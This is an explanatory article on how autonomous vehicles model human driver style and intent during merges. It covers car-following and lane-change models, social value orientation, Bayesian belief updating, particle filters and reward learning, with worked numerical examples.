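# How autonomous vehicles infer human driver style and act under uncertainty about intent

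## Why an autonomous vehicle has to guess what other drivers want

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a human driver. People still drive most of the vehicles around it. Engineers call this mixed traffic, and much of the difficulty of driving in it comes from the human drivers.

Much of driving doesn't require guessing what other drivers want. On an empty highway a vehicle only has to keep its lane, and at some junctions traffic lights determine who goes first. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a long review of the field, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the word "interaction" only for cases where road users influence each other because they may soon want the same piece of road. Traffic law gives limited help in those cases. It forbids a driver who changes lanes in heavy traffic from hitting anyone, but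 it doesn't specify who should open a gap for whom. People settle that by custom and by small signals, such as waving, indicating or easing off the accelerator. Often the car's motion is the only signal. Wang and colleagues argue that a vehicle that fails to recognise how aggressive another driver is will be either unsafe or too cautious.

### One merge, from sensors to steering

An autonomous vehicle on a ramp must join a highway before its lane ends. A human driver in the nearest highway lane is slightly behind it, traveling at about the same speed. If neither changes speed, both will reach the merge point at about the same time. The vehicle can speed up and merge ahead of the driver, or brake and merge behind. The driver may slow down to leave room, or may hold speed and close the gap.

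If the vehicle merges ahead of the driver and the driver yields, nobody loses more than a second or two, but if the driver doesn't yield, somebody has to brake hard or the two collide. Dropping back works well enough when the driver holds speed, but when the driver is yielding, both cars slow down and wait for each other while the vehicle runs out of ramp.

The software usually handles this decision in stages. The first is sensing, in which cameras, radar and laser rangefinders produce a list of nearby objects with the position and velocity of each. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) represents a car's physical state as its position along and across the road and its speed in each of those directions. These four numbers do not include what the driver intends to do.

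Prediction uses that list, the last few seconds of motion and usually a map to generate possible futures. For the driver on the highway, it might give a 60% probability that the car slows and a gap opens, and a 40% probability that it holds its speed. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, then looks for a course of action that does well on safety, progress and comfort across those futures. It sends the result to the controllers for the steering, throttle and brakes.

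The cycle repeats many times during a single merge. A common scheme is receding horizon control, which *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes. The planner makes a plan for a limited stretch of time, the robot carries out only the beginning of it, and the planner replaces it with a new plan when fresh measurements arrive. The vehicle on the ramp can therefore start to go ahead and then brake instead, but only while there is enough ramp left to do so.

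Information can be lost between prediction and planning. If the predictor passes on only its most likely path, the planner cannot allow for the 40% chance that the driver holds speed. Less obviously, when prediction finishes before planning starts, the forecast for the human driver cannot depend on what the vehicle is about to do. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), a paper on robots in crowds, nearly every study before 2010 of robots moving among people used this predict-then-act design.

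### One driver slows down

Suppose the car on the highway slows from 100 to 95 kilometres per hour as the vehicle comes up the ramp. The vehicle's sensors can measure the drop quite accurately, but they cannot detect why the car slowed, and what happens next depends on the reason.

The driver may have seen the vehicle and intend to let it in. If so, the gap will keep opening, and the vehicle should take it. Intent here is what a driver means to do in the next few seconds.

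The driver may instead have slowed because the car in front slowed and they like to keep a long distance from it. The slowing then reflects driver style, meaning lasting tendencies such as preferred gap, speed and readiness to yield. The autonomous vehicle on the ramp would be wrong to read it as an invitation to merge, but the gap may still be usable, and a driver who likes long gaps will probably drop back once the vehicle is in.

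The driver may instead be looking at a phone and have let the accelerator slip. Distraction is a momentary state, so the driver could look up, notice the lost speed and accelerate just as the vehicle moves across. A driver who does not look up will brake late if the merge is tight. Merging is therefore dangerous in this case, even though a courteous driver who slowed by the same five kilometres per hour would be making room for the vehicle.

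A driver's internal state is everything about the driver that affects behaviour but that no sensor can read directly. It consists of intent, style and attention, which change at different rates. Intent can change within a second, sometimes in response to what the autonomous vehicle has just done. Style lasts for the whole trip and longer, so the vehicle can gather evidence about it for as long as the other car stays in view. Distraction comes and goes. Style affects intent but does not determine it, since a driver who usually makes room may not do so when late for work. Many models simplify this by allowing only a limited set of driver types, such as one that yields and one that does not.

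### Belief and two kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous vehicle's software cannot directly observe another driver's internal state, but it can assign a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief, and the software updates it using Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

In an invented example, a vehicle starts with even odds that another driver will yield. Drivers who are going to yield slow down at this point 60% of the time, and drivers who are not going to yield slow down 20% of the time. When the vehicle sees the driver slow down, it multiplies each starting probability by the matching frequency, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for yielding and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for not yielding. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.40, gives probabilities of 75% and 25%. The vehicle would then update these new probabilities in the same way after a second clue.

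A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical framework for choosing actions based on a belief. For the merge, the first question is whether waiting would make that belief more precise. Sunberg and Kochenderfer distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which it cannot. They class uncertainty about a driver's internal state as epistemic, but grant that much of the uncertainty in driving is aleatory for practical purposes. Their simulated highway includes both kinds. Each driver has fixed habits that the vehicle could learn by watching, but each car's acceleration also has small random disturbances that watching longer would not help predict.

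The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If another second of observation would show whether the driver is yielding, the vehicle may do better to hold back until then. Waiting does not help with a burst tyre or with unevenness in how someone presses a pedal, so the vehicle needs a margin of space. A planner that treats all uncertainty as irreducible keeps a wide margin even from a driver who has plainly yielded, while one that treats its best guess as fact leaves too small a margin.

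On the road, reducible and irreducible uncertainty are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. A good enough camera could in principle detect that a driver is distracted, but a camera may see little through the windscreen of a car some way behind. Similarly, if the vehicle would need ten seconds of watching to learn what sort of driver it is dealing with, and the ramp ends in three, it has to treat that uncertainty as if it were irreducible.

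### The freezing robot problem

Uncertainty about other people can bring a robot to a standstill. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, 2010) describes this problem in dense crowds. When the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every way forward to be too dangerous, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though a workable path usually exists.

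Trautman's later thesis gives the fullest account, and it starts with the obvious suspect, the quality of the predictions. A simple predictor assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity apart from random accelerations. With no new measurements to correct it, the spread of its forecast grows at every step:

Σ(next) = A Σ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the person's position and speed are. A carries that uncertainty forward one time step, W is the size of the random accelerations, and F converts them into changes in position and speed. The first term keeps the old uncertainty and includes how uncertainty about speed leads to uncertainty about position. The second term adds more uncertainty at each step.

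If a driver on a highway speeds up or slows down by one metre per second squared and the predictor has not foreseen it, the car will be eight metres from its predicted position after four seconds. If two such cars have 20 metres of clear road between them, the one in front may be eight metres further back than predicted and the one behind eight metres further forward. That leaves four metres, less than the length of an ordinary car. In dense traffic, a planner that rules out every place where a car might be will therefore have nowhere to go.

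Trautman's main point is that better prediction does not solve the problem. Even if the robot had every person's exact path, there would be no room between people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. It would have to go all the way round them, even though they would have let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The robot fails because its software predicts each person's path as if the robot were not there. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that overcautious predictions can block every path, but that even perfect ones do not help if the software has no model of cooperation between robot and humans.

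People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little. Trautman built this joint collision avoidance into a predictor and tested it on a robot in a California Institute of Technology dining hall, over 488 runs during busy hours. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. At crowd densities near one person per square metre, that version did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control.

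Those numbers come from one dining hall and a robot among people on foot, where a misjudgement does much less harm than at highway speed. The reasoning still applies to the ramp. In dense traffic there may be no gap long enough to enter safely if the driver behind does nothing. Human drivers merge anyway, because they count on that driver to slow down. A planner that treats the other cars as unresponsive will wait for a gap that never comes and stop at the end of the ramp, where it needs a longer gap because it must now start from rest.

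A complete stop is the extreme case. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to robots that move at the wrong pace for the people around them, such as an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not actually freeze until the density reached 0.55. Creeping is not a safe fallback either. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that caution unlike that of human drivers can itself be dangerous, and Wang and colleagues warn that a vehicle wavering between yielding and going confuses everyone else.

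Software that assumes people always make room could avoid freezing, but it would then pull out in front of a driver who does not. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* counts overaggressive behaviour as part of the same failure, and gives the example of a robot that joins a stream of pedestrians too fast. The vehicle on the ramp has to rely on some cooperation to get onto the highway, and how much it can safely rely on depends on the other driver.

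### Driverless services in late 2026

Driverless vehicles now face such decisions in ordinary traffic every day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads in the United States. Its service reached 14 cities in early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas followed within two weeks (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). In October, its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla carries passengers without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, most recently Fort Worth (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October, though not all of it is driverless. The places where it runs without a driver include Shenzhen and Dubai (杨,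 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If its cars misjudged another driver once in every 100,000 rides, that would happen three or four times a week.

Autonomous vehicle companies publish little about how their software represents other drivers. The software could keep an explicit estimate of a driver's style, such as a number for how readily the driver yields. It could also rely on a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict paths directly. Such a network may well respond to signs of impatience, but whatever it has learned about impatience is stored without a label among its many internal parameters. After a bad merge, engineers could look up an explicit estimate to see how the software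 had classified the driver, but a learned predictor may not contain one. Outsiders have even less information, because a crash report or recall filing can establish that a prediction was wrong without showing whether the software had estimated the driver's style at all.

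## Describing driver style with a few parameters

Software that explicitly estimates a driver's style usually stores the estimate as a few numbers in a model of how people drive. Traffic engineers wrote the most common of these models to simulate traffic jams. Others come from economics and social psychology and describe what a driver wants instead of what a driver does.

### Following distance and lane changes

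The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce jams on German freeways, and Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, applied it to different kinds of driver. In their version the driver's acceleration is

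dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's current speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the greatest acceleration the driver uses. The exponent δ, which Kesting and colleagues set to 4, controls how the acceleration fades as the car approaches v₀. The actual gap to the car in front, from bumper to bumper, is s. The gap the driver wants is s\*, which depends on the situation:

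s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

s₀ is the distance the driver keeps even at a standstill, T is the preferred time gap in seconds, Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the one in front, and b is the braking the driver finds comfortable. When the actual gap is much longer than s\*, the last term of the first formula is close to zero and the driver speeds up towards v₀. When the gap is shorter than s\*, that term dominates and the driver brakes.

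Kesting and colleagues chose values for three kinds of car driver. The last two rows below show the results of using these values in the formula for s\* at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour).

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance s₀ (m) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
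| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Desired gap, both cars at the same speed (m) | 49 | 39.5 | 26 |
| Desired gap, closing at 5 m/s (m) | 111.5 | 77 | 51.5 |

When the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, the timid driver wants a gap of 4 + 25 × 1.8 = 49 metres and the aggressive driver wants 1 + 25 × 1.0 = 26 metres. Suppose an autonomous vehicle, also travelling at 25 metres per second, merges 30 metres ahead of each of them. According to the IDM, the timid driver brakes at 2.3 m/s², more than twice their comfortable rate. The aggressive driver, who has more room than they want, speeds up very slightly.

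The gap that drivers settle into can be much longer than s\*, because a driver who is already near their desired speed has little reason to close the gap. Under the IDM, the timid driver at 90 kilometres per hour ends up about 84 metres behind the car ahead, and the aggressive driver about 29 metres. An observer cannot tell from an 84-metre gap alone whether the driver likes long gaps or does not want to go any faster.

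Treiber and colleagues developed the IDM to explain traffic, and their simulations used identical drivers. They compared the results with recorded traffic breakdowns and varied only T from one stretch of road to another. The model's success in reproducing jams is therefore weak evidence that its parameters describe individual people. Kesting and colleagues chose their timid and aggressive values as plausible examples, and suggested randomly varying each driver's parameters by about 20% around those values.

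The usual companion to the IDM is a lane-change rule called MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver first checks that the change would not force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard:

ãₙ ≥ −b_safe

The driver then changes lanes only if

ã_c − a_c + p (ãₙ − aₙ + ã_o − a_o) > Δa_th

Each a is a car's acceleration before the lane change, and each ã is the acceleration it would have afterward. The IDM can supply both. The subscript c stands for the car considering the change, n for the car that would be behind it in the new lane, and o for the car behind it now. The limit b_safe is the hardest braking the driver is willing to impose, and the threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor p is the weight given to the other two drivers' gains and losses, which are ignored at p = 0 and count as much as the driver's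 own at p = 1.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer give timid drivers a politeness p of 1 and a threshold of 0.2 m/s², and aggressive drivers zero for both. Suppose a lane change would let a driver accelerate by an extra 0.8 m/s², make the new follower brake at 0.9 m/s², and let the old follower accelerate by an extra 0.2 m/s². The left side of the rule is 0.8 − 0.7p. This equals 0.8 for the aggressive driver, who changes lanes, and 0.1 for the timid driver, who stays because the value is below the threshold. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) also allows negative politeness, which means a driver counts other people's braking as a benefit. It reserves "aggressive" for such drivers and calls a driver with p = 0 "egoistic".

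Neither formula covers whether a highway driver will let in a vehicle from a ramp, which is the choice that matters most to that vehicle. An IDM driver reacts only to the car directly ahead and ignores the merging vehicle until it is in the lane. MOBIL's politeness parameter affects the driver's own lane changes, not whether they slow down for someone else's. Modellers therefore have to add yielding separately. For example, *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) simulates an on-ramp where human drivers follow the IDM, but half of those in the lane next to the ramp are uncooperative during training and a quarter during testing.

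### What a driver wants

Reward models start from the driver's aims and assume that the driver chooses actions that serve them. They can therefore make predictions, including about yielding, in situations for which nobody has written a rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, score driving on three scales from 0 to 1. The first, h, rises with the time left before the car would hit the one in front. The second, τ, measures progress, and the third, e, is highest when the driver keeps a steady speed and stays in lane. The driver's reward is

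r = w₁h + w₂τ + w₃e

or zero if the car crashes or leaves the road. The three weights are the driver's style. Someone with weights (0, 1, 0) cares only about getting there quickly.

People do not always choose what is best for them, so Li and colleagues give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the driver can expect if they start with that action. In an invented example that looks only one step ahead, slowing down scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for progress, while holding speed scores 0.3 and 0.6. A driver who cares only about safety slows down with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.3), or 65%. A driver who cares only about progress slows down 45% of the time. The difference between the two drivers grows when the rewards add up over several steps.

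Social value orientation (SVO) brings in the other person's reward. It is an angle φ, and the driver tries to maximise

R = r_self cos φ + r_other sin φ

At an SVO angle φ of 0 degrees, the driver considers only their own reward, at 90 degrees only the other person's, and at 45 degrees both equally. Poots traces the idea of placing people on such a ring to the psychologist Griesinger and co-workers. If slowing down lowers a driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the merging vehicle's by 3, the driver yields when 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, or at any angle above about 18 degrees. If yielding lowers the driver's reward by 3 and raises the other's by only 1, the angle must exceed about 72 degrees. A driver at 45 degrees would yield in the first case but not in the second, so SVO does not by itself determine whether someone yields. Engineers can also give the autonomous vehicle its own SVO.

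Li and colleagues reduce the ring to four driver types: altruistic (90 degrees), prosocial (45), egoistic (0) and competitive (−45). For prosocial and competitive drivers, they use weights of one half instead of the 0.71 that the cosine and sine would give. This leaves the drivers' preferences the same but makes their choices somewhat more random, because the probability of an action depends on the size of the reward. Li and colleagues also assume that a driver who cares about others does not know what those others want, and weighs safety, progress and effort equally on their behalf.

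Self-interest can also be hard to distinguish from consideration. A driver who slows for a merging car may be prosocial, or may be egoistic but place a heavy weight on their own safety. The two drivers could treat the next merging car differently if letting it in involved no danger.

Level-k models, which Li and colleagues count among the game-theoretic approaches, describe drivers by how far they reason about each other. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering what others will do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to level-1 drivers, and so on. If level-0 drivers always hold their speed at a merge, a level-1 driver gives way to avoid a crash. A level-2 driver expects others to give way, and so goes first. Two level-2 drivers who meet will both try to go first, because each wrongly expects the other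 to give way. A higher level does not mean a more aggressive or more considerate driver, because the pattern would reverse if the modeller assumed that level-0 drivers always give way.

### Questionnaires and clusters

Psychologists often ask people how they drive. In the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory (Taubman-Ben-Ari, Mikulincer and Gillath, 2004), drivers rate how well statements about their feelings and habits at the wheel describe them, and their answers give scores for styles such as angry, anxious, risky and careful. Questionnaires can capture motives that cameras cannot record. However, *The influence of achievement goals on objective driving behavior* notes that people who report on their own driving misremember, want to look good and give rough estimates. An autonomous vehicle also cannot question the driver behind it, so self-reports are mainly useful as labels for training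 data. *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024) pairs recordings of 100 people on one fixed route with a subjective style label for each. At least 57 of them drove buses, taxis or ride-hailing cars for a living, so they are not a typical sample of highway drivers.

Clustering derives labels from the driving itself. *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics* describes each Chinese ride-hailing driver in its sample by six numbers: the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration and deceleration. The k-means algorithm then sorts the drivers into three groups by repeatedly moving each driver to the group with the nearest average. K-means produces as many groups as the analyst requests, even if the drivers are spread evenly, so finding three clusters is not evidence that three kinds of driver exist.

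### Whether drivers have a stable style

All these descriptions assume that a driver's style lasts. The assumption is useful to a vehicle if, in the same conditions, one person's driving varies less between occasions than it differs from other people's.

A driver's parameters seem to stay consistent over a single stretch of road. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) splits recorded trajectories in two and fits the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to each half. The parameters are more similar between two halves of one trajectory than between different drivers, especially when the recording is long. However, both halves come from the same trip, so similar traffic may explain part of the resemblance.

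In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people complete up to four drives of about eight minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. Differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes. This is strong evidence that drivers are consistent, but only within one session of about an hour, and the volunteers came from a university mailing list. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that people spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because people kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and they now followed trucks more often. An observer could easily misread the longer gaps as a sign that the drivers had become more careful.

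On real roads the conditions vary more. In *Characterisation of motorway driving style using naturalistic driving data*, Itkonen, Lehtonen and Selpi (2020) describe an earlier study by Ericsson in which 12 people drove a fixed route in Lund, Sweden. Road type had a larger effect on speed and acceleration than who was driving. Itkonen and colleagues add that when researchers fit car-following models to real trajectories, the variation within one driver on one trip can be larger than the variation between drivers.

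Comparisons of variation between drivers and variation within drivers depend heavily on the fitting method. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports that, for the same set of highway recordings, the variance between drivers was 5.9 times the variance within drivers under one way of fitting the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 0.6 times under another.

The largest test, *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), gathered 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 volunteers in 115 car models and removed the periods when automation was active. The driving situation and the vehicle explained between 29% and 60% of the variance in simple behavioural statistics, so much of what looks like style in such statistics reflects what people drive and where. After correction for both, a program could still identify drivers at four times the rate of chance, so some personal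 differences remained.

A stricter test used pairs of one-minute recordings that matched in car model, type of situation, speed and following distance. The task was to tell whether both recordings came from the same driver. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, simple summary measures scored 0.55 and a neural network scored 0.81. People seem to have a recognisable way of driving, but a few summary measures may not capture it.

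Knowing a driver's style also did little to improve predictions of their next move. When Wang, Li and Zhou gave a predictor five minutes of a person's earlier driving, its error in predicting motion five seconds ahead fell by about 0.8%. That probably understates the value of style in a merge, because the average includes many moments when drivers of any style would do much the same. The predictor also had the last five seconds of motion, which already reflect some of the driver's habits. Even so, designers should not expect knowledge of style alone to remove much uncertainty about what a driver will do. The volunteers were not typical drivers, since they had all installed an aftermarket driving device. Half of them also supplied no more than about 20 minutes of driving in moving traffic.

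Style also shifts with recent experience. Most drivers leave a longer time gap after a jam, and Kesting and colleagues model this by letting T grow by a factor of up to 1.8, with an adjustment time of about five minutes. The full increase would raise the aggressive driver's gap from 1.0 to 1.8 seconds, the same gap the timid driver prefers on an open road. An autonomous vehicle that met the aggressive driver just beyond a jam could easily mistake them for a timid one. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2019 simulator study in which Paschalidis and co-workers found that stress changes how people accelerate and brake behind another car. In *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives*, most of 17 simulator drivers were cautious at the start and end of a trip and more aggressive in the middle.

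Some drivers are also more consistent than others. In *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021), most mild drivers varied little, and the four most variable drivers were three "normal" drivers and one "dynamic" one. A model can allow for this by treating each driver's style as a mixture. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023) describes each driver as sometimes aggressive and sometimes normal or calm, in proportions that differ between drivers. On this view, one aggressive manoeuvre is evidence about a driver's style, but the vehicle should still expect calm behaviour some of the time.

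### What three labels leave out

Planners often reduce style to "timid", "normal" and "aggressive" because they then have to track only three probabilities. The first drawback is a loss of precision. For the time gaps in the table above, the natural dividing lines are the midpoints between neighbouring types, 1.25 and 1.65 seconds. Two "normal" drivers can then differ by almost 0.4 seconds, or almost 10 metres at 25 metres per second. Drivers who prefer 1.64 and 1.66 seconds get different labels, although their gaps differ by only half a metre at that speed.

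Labels also group habits that need not occur together. Itkonen and colleagues measured ten aspects of how 76 people drove on Swedish motorways, with at least 135 minutes of driving per person. They found two main factors. One combines short following distances with sharp acceleration and braking, and the other combines high speed with frequent lane changes. The correlation between them was only 0.23 and not statistically significant, so a driver who goes fast and changes lanes often may still follow other cars smoothly. Two dimensions captured 67% of the variation between drivers. The best single scale captured 45%, and three labels along that scale would capture less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulate some drivers whose parameters all depend on one "aggressiveness" number and others whose parameters vary independently.

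A label can make a driver look less stable than they are, because a driver near the line between two styles can change label after a very small change in behaviour. Only 31.79% of the Chinese ride-hailing drivers kept the same style in every period, but just 3.93% changed significantly, and the rest shifted slightly in risk level. *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment* reports a similar pattern. Of its 23 participants, 13 kept one label throughout, and only two of the other ten moved between "aggressive" and "conservative".

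The meaning of a label also depends on the sample. An "aggressive" ride-hailing driver in the Chinese study is aggressive compared with the other ride-hailing drivers in that study. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) includes social and cultural norms among the causes of driving habits, so the same behaviour could be ordinary in one city and aggressive in another. The Swedish, Chinese and Australian figures here cannot show how large such differences are, because the researchers used different roads, vehicles and measures. A company that moves its cars to a new city would have to measure local driving before relying on its old labels.

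A vehicle can avoid labels by estimating quantities such as T and v₀ directly, but it then has to learn more from the same few seconds of motion. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* uses smartphone recordings to count the trips needed before a person's rates of harsh braking, speeding and phone use settle. Aggressive drivers' rates settle after less monitoring than cautious drivers' rates do. A vehicle on a ramp, however, usually sees only a small part of one trip by each driver.

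## Inferring style and intent from observed motion

An autonomous vehicle that observes another car for a few seconds can try to infer what the other driver is about to do and how that driver generally behaves. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), who reviewed 200 models of driver behaviour, call these tasks intention estimation and trait estimation, and treat motion prediction as a separate task. Bayes' rule works for both intention and trait estimation.

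### Updating a belief step by step

Suppose, in another invented merge, that an autonomous vehicle on a ramp starts with a belief of 0.6 that the driver on the highway will yield. In any one second, a driver who is going to yield slows visibly with probability 0.7. A driver who is not going to yield slows with probability 0.2, perhaps because of traffic ahead. If b is the current belief and o is what the vehicle observes, the new belief is

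b′ = b P(o | yield) / [b P(o | yield) + (1 − b) P(o | not yield)]

If the driver slows, the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bottom adds the chance that the driver won't yield but slows anyway, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, for a total of 0.50. The belief that the driver will yield rises to 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. The vehicle starts the next second from 0.84, and if the driver slows again, the belief rises to 0.588 / 0.620, or about 0.95. If the driver holds speed in the first second instead, the vehicle uses the probabilities of not slowing, 0.3 and 0.8, and the belief falls to 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36.

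The arithmetic is quicker with odds, where a belief of 0.6 is 1.5 to 1. Each second in which the driver slows multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each second without slowing multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the driver slows in one second and holds speed in another, the odds become 1.97 to 1, or a belief of 0.66, regardless of which happens first.

That is reasonable for a lasting style, but intent can change within a second, so the latest clue should count for more. Engineers can therefore include a small chance that the driver changes their mind between observations. With a 5% chance in each direction, a belief of 0.84 falls to 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.81 before the next clue arrives, so old evidence gradually loses weight.

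The multiplication is also valid only if every clue is new. A sensor that records ten frames a second will capture a single press of the brake pedal in many frames. If the software counted ten of those frames as ten separate slowings, the odds would rise from 1.5:1 to more than 400,000:1.

### From rewards to probabilities

Engineers could get figures such as 0.7 and 0.2 by counting in recorded traffic, but only for situations that occur often in the recordings. A reward model can supply them for any situation. The usual link is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, likelihood:

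P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, θ))

Here θ is the driver type, Q(a, θ) is the total reward a driver of that type can expect after action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β describes how reliably the driver picks better actions. The driver chooses at random if β is zero and almost always takes the best action if β is very large. The exp(Q) rule described earlier is the case where β is 1.

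With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in reward. For a driver who is going to yield, a 0.7 probability of slowing at β = 1 means that slowing is worth 0.85 units more than holding speed. For a driver who is not going to yield, a 0.2 probability means that slowing is worth 1.39 units less. The table keeps these differences fixed and changes β. The last column starts from a belief of 0.6.

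| β | Chance that a yielder slows | Chance that a non-yielder slows | Belief after one slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 84% | 6% | 0.96 |

β therefore controls how fast the vehicle becomes confident in its inferences. If engineers set it too high, the software treats a touch of the brakes as near proof that the driver will yield, while setting it too low means the software learns little from the motion it observes.

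A vehicle's sensors measure where another car is but not which action its driver chose, so a real filter has to work from positions. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the merging model described earlier to do this. The software generates up to 225 possible six-second paths for the other car, including lane changes and abandoned lane changes. For each driver type, the Boltzmann rule gives every path a probability. The software checks how closely each path's first step matches the car's new position, allowing for random disturbance. It multiplies the closeness of each match by the path's probability and adds up the results to get the likelihood for that type. Finally, it multiplies each type's likelihood by the previous belief in that type and rescales the new beliefs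 so that they add up to 1.

The filter tracks 22 driver types and initially gives each the same probability. Seven sets of weights on safety, progress and effort are each combined with three social value orientations (prosocial, egoistic and competitive) to make 21 types. The last type is the altruist, which needs only one entry because an altruist's own weights don't affect their behavior.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 6,774 trajectories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The mean error in predicted position stayed below 4 metres for predictions covering one to nine seconds. Watching a car for longer reduced the largest errors and the spread of errors. The recordings do not include each driver's true type, so the test could not check whether the filter inferred the right one. In a simulated merge, the software correctly identified an altruistic driver within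 about two seconds, but this was an easy case because the simulated driver followed the behavioural model that the filter assumed.

### Particle filters

A vehicle can track a list of 22 types, but it can't list every style when style is made of continuous quantities. Even ten values for each of the five main parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would give 100,000 combinations to update for every nearby car. A particle filter uses a smaller set of guesses, called particles, and concentrates them around the values that best fit the evidence. Each particle is a complete set of parameter values with a weight.

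For example, three particles might have preferred time gaps T of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, and otherwise share the parameters of the "normal" driver in the earlier table. The observed car is 40 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. The IDM predicts that the observed car will accelerate at 0.32 m/s² if T is 1.0 seconds, slow down at 0.24 m/s² if it is 1.4, and slow down at 0.98 m/s² if it is 1.8. The autonomous vehicle measures the car slowing down at 0.30 m/s². If unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the particles' weights change from one third each to 10%, 83% and 7% respectively.

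The software then draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and poor ones tend to disappear. It usually shifts each copy slightly, because identical copies would add no new guesses. After several rounds, the spread of the particles shows the remaining uncertainty about T. The main danger is that one odd measurement early on eliminates every particle near the true value, and the filter then settles on a wrong value while showing little uncertainty. Using more particles makes this less likely but takes more computing time.

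### Learning rewards from recorded driving

The Boltzmann likelihood needs a reward function, and engineers can learn one from recordings through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it likely. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, use the common maximum-entropy form, in which the probability of a whole trajectory ζ is

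p(ζ | ω) = exp(ω · f(ζ)) / Σ exp(ω · f(ζ′))

The vector f(ζ) contains features of the trajectory, and ω holds the weight the driver gives to each one. Qiu and colleagues use speed, closeness to the car in front and jerkiness as features. The sum covers other trajectories ζ′ the driver could have taken. The learning procedure searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

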